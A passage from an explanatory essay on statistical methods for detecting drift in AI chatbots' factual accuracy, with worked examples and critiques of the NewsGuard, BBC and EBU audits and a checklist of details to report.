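A test that finds no significant change may simply have been too small. Kaplan reports two figures to prevent this misreading. The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that the test would detect in 80% of attempts:

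minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

In the invented case, this is 7.8 points for the one-day design and 3.5 points for the five-day design. The original March and June test was therefore unlikely to detect a fall of 4 points, and its designer could have known this beforehand. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend using this kind of calculation to decide how many runs to make.

The other figure, the equivalence bound, describes a result after the test. It is the smallest range centered on zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval for the change in score. Suppose the June score had been 79.5%, a fall of half a point. With the one-day design, the interval would run from a fall of 5.1 points to a rise of 4.1, so the bound would be ±5.1 points. With the five-day design, it would be ±2.5. A tester using either design could report no significant change, but only one using the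 five-day design could rule out a loss of four points.

A bound applies only to the configuration the tester used. At a dose of 75%, Kaplan's model was within ±3 points of its reference with reasoning on, but fell 30 points without it.

### What carries over to truthfulness

Kaplan's procedure can be reused here, but the numbers can't. Kaplan tested traits such as compliance with harmful requests rather than factual accuracy, and the changes came from deliberate training rather than provider updates.

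Kaplan asked each question in six wordings but treated the question, not the wording, as the independent unit, because answers to different wordings of one question tend to agree. This correlation increased the variance of a comparison by up to three times. Likewise, six ways of asking when the bridge opened test one fact, so a tester who counts them as six questions will understate the error.

Messing and Kaplan report different amounts of variance from grading because they measured different things. Messing measured how much a score could change with a different grader. Across 141 replies to safety prompts, differences in strictness between three AI graders made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements about particular replies made up a further 16.7%. Kaplan used one grader for both versions of a model, so its general strictness cancelled out, and measured only how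 much its labels varied when it graded the same replies again. This inconsistency contributed 2% to 16%.

In a repeat test, one grader should therefore mark the saved March replies and the June replies together, mixed at random and without dates. Even then, if an update makes replies longer and the grader is lenient towards long replies, the score will rise although the facts are no better. A second and third grader can reveal this. In Messing's projections for the safety data, using three graders and three prompt wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding eight repeats and two more wordings would have cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Short factual answers probably cause fewer disagreements than borderline safety replies, so testers should run a small trial with several graders before taking on such costs.

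### Control systems

Testing on more days with a fixed grader can show that a score really fell, but not why. To find the cause, the tester needs control systems in which only some parts can change. The table combines two models with two sources of documents, again with invented scores.

| System | Documents | March | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | Live web, its own search | 80.0% | 76.0% | −4.0 |
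| Open model with fixed weights | Live web, public search engine | 62.0% | 59.5% | −2.5 |
| The assistant's model through the API | Frozen corpus | 72.0% | 71.0% | −1.0 |
| Open model with fixed weights | Frozen corpus | 58.0% | 58.2% | +0.2 |

In the last row nothing should change. A large difference there would point to the tester's own software or grader, or to chance. The open model on the live web lost 2.5 points, which can only come from the web, the search engine or chance. Subtracting this loss gives an estimate of what the provider's changes did:

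−4.0 − (−2.5) = −1.5 points

Running the hosted model on the frozen corpus gives a second estimate, −1.0 points, which covers changes to the model but not to the product's search, filters or hidden instructions. The two estimates are similar, and most of the fall seems to come from the web.

But the subtraction adds noise. If each change has a run-to-run error of 1.8 points, the difference between two changes has an error of 2.5 points, even if the daily error affects both systems equally and cancels. Testing on five days in each period would reduce this error to 1.1 points, but the estimated effect of −1.5 points would still not be significant.

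The subtraction also depends on four assumptions:

- The open model has stayed the same, including its serving software, processor and settings as well as its weights.
- Both systems search the same index, with the same ranking and region.
- A change in the web costs both systems the same number of points.
- The effects of the web and of an update add up, so that an update doesn't change how well the assistant copes with bad pages.

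The tester can largely, though perhaps not completely, ensure that the first assumption holds. Kaplan ran the unmodified model in every session as a control, and its scores varied by up to about 3 points across servers, possibly in part by chance. Differences of that size between sessions therefore don't count as drift in the study.

A product's private search undermines the second assumption. Chen and Koudas found that OpenAI's search returns mostly different pages from Google's. If the private index loses the history society's page and Google keeps it, the open model still finds that the bridge opened in 1894 but the assistant doesn't. Subtracting one change from the other would then wrongly attribute index drift to an update. A tester could instead use a pinned version of a hosted model with the provider's own search tool as the control. Its search would probably be closer to the product's,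 but the tester would have to trust the provider to keep the pinned version unchanged, and the chatbot may search differently from the API.

The assumption of equal losses is doubtful even when the models share a search engine, because a model that can answer many questions without search loses less when pages disappear. The tester should therefore run at least two control models, one that can answer many questions without search and one that can answer few. If the two controls give very different corrections, the tester can't tell from the scores how much of the fall came from the provider's changes.

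### NewsGuard's year of audits

Repeated public audits face the same difficulties on a larger scale. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, regularly tests how chatbots respond to false claims in the news. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* gives the results of the first round, in which ten chatbots each answered 30 prompts. Of the 300 replies, 90 repeated a false claim, 88 declined to answer and 122 refuted the claim.

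NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. The shares of refuted claims below equal 100% minus the two published figures.

| Reply | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Refuted the claim | 51% | 65% |

The headline is correct, but the opposite headline would be too, because the share of replies that refuted the claim rose by 14 points. The "fail rate" in NewsGuard's monthly reports, which adds declined answers to false ones, fell from 49% to 35%. On the score that deducts p points for each wrong answer, the 2025 chatbots do better than the earlier ones if p is below about 0.8 and worse if it is above.

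NewsGuard kept much of its method the same. Its *AI False Claims Monitor* describes the three grades, which the company's own analysts assign. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that the prompts imitate three kinds of user: an innocent one, one who asks leading questions and one who wants to produce propaganda.

The claims tested change from edition to edition because the audit follows the news. According to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the fail rate fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July. NewsGuard suggests that July may have had fewer fast-moving events, in which false claims spread before fact-checkers can respond. In August the rate was back at 35%. The share of replies that repeated a false claim rose 15 points in one month, from 20% in July to 35% in August, nearly matching the headline's 17-point increase over a whole year.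 Measured from the first edition, which reported 30%, the increase is 5 points.

The number of replies makes the comparison look more precise than it is. With 300 replies in each edition, a naive calculation gives the difference between 18% and 35% a standard error of 3.5 points and a z of 4.8. But recent editions test only ten false claims, and if the August editions did the same, 30 replies concern each claim. A claim that fools one chatbot is likely to fool others. If ρ is the correlation between replies about the same claim and m is the number of such replies, the variance grows by the factor

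1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With m = 30 and an invented correlation of 0.2, the factor is 6.8, which raises the standard error to 9.2 points and lowers z to 1.8. The large swings from month to month suggest that a standard error this large is realistic.

The set of chatbots also changed, from 11 in July 2025 to 10 in August. In the first edition, the worst chatbot repeated false claims in 70% of its replies and the best in 7%, so adding or dropping one can move the average by several points.

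The firmest result is that the chatbots stopped declining to answer. The share of declined answers fell from 31% to 0% across ten chatbots, which is hard to explain by a different set of claims, and the cause is known. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had updated the chatbots to answer more prompts and given them web access. The audit also shows that chatbots often repeated false claims in August 2025, but it does not show that the same chatbot had become twice as likely to repeat the same kind of claim, or that web search was responsible. NewsGuard blames search for drawing on unreliable websites, which is plausible, but the chatbots also began answering more prompts in the same year.

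To measure a trend, an audit of this kind could retest the chatbots on the previous edition's claims alongside the new ones, which would allow a paired comparison. Fact-checks published in the meantime would make the old claims easier, so a fixed open model with live search should answer them too, as a control. NewsGuard could also choose new claims that have all circulated for the same number of days.

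Later results don't settle the trend either. The audit has since become quarterly, and NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots tested on ten new false claims repeated them in more than 28% of replies. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports surprisingly good results from an experiment with two NewsGuard researchers. That experiment used 30 questions about narratives that China, Iran and Russia had promoted, some of which had been online for months, and it also tested search engines, so its results can't be compared with the 28% or the 35% to show progress.

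### The BBC and EBU studies

The BBC tested how AI assistants answer questions about the news and published the results in early 2025. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, extended this work that October in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters, in 18 countries and 14 languages, reviewed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

The expansion changed the publishers, languages and reviewers at the same time as the assistants changed. The EBU report therefore says that the combined results from all publishers can't be compared directly with the BBC's first study. A like-for-like comparison has to use the BBC's part of the new study. The EBU (2025) press release describes some improvement on the BBC's earlier results but still many errors.

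Even with the same broadcaster, a lower error rate could mean that the assistants improved, the news was easier to report, or the reviewers became more lenient. If the BBC still has the replies from its first study, its journalists could test the last explanation by regrading a sample of them mixed with new ones.

The wide coverage supports the conclusion that the problem isn't confined to English or to one broadcaster. The relevant figure for truthfulness is the 20% of answers with major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. The press release also reports significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers, but that figure is largely due to poor sourcing, and an answer with a missing or unsuitable source can still be true.

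### What to report

Someone who wants to repeat a test needs to know the following:

- Date: the day, hour and time zone of every run.
- Region: the country and language of the requests, and any search location the tester set.
- Account type: free, paid or not logged in, and how many accounts the tester used.
- Interface: website, app or API, and which company hosted it.
- Model and tool names: the exact identifiers, including the version of the search tool, and any codes that came back with the answers.
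- Settings: temperature, reasoning effort, whether search was on, and any stored memory or instructions of the tester's own.
- Runs: the number of questions, of runs per day and of days, the order of the questions, and how the tester treated failed requests.
- Logs: the full replies, search queries and sources, with the text of the pages or a hash of it, and the grade of each reply.
- Answer-key date: the day on which someone last checked the key, and the period for which each answer holds.
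- Grader: the person or model, its version and instructions, and how often it agreed with a second grader.
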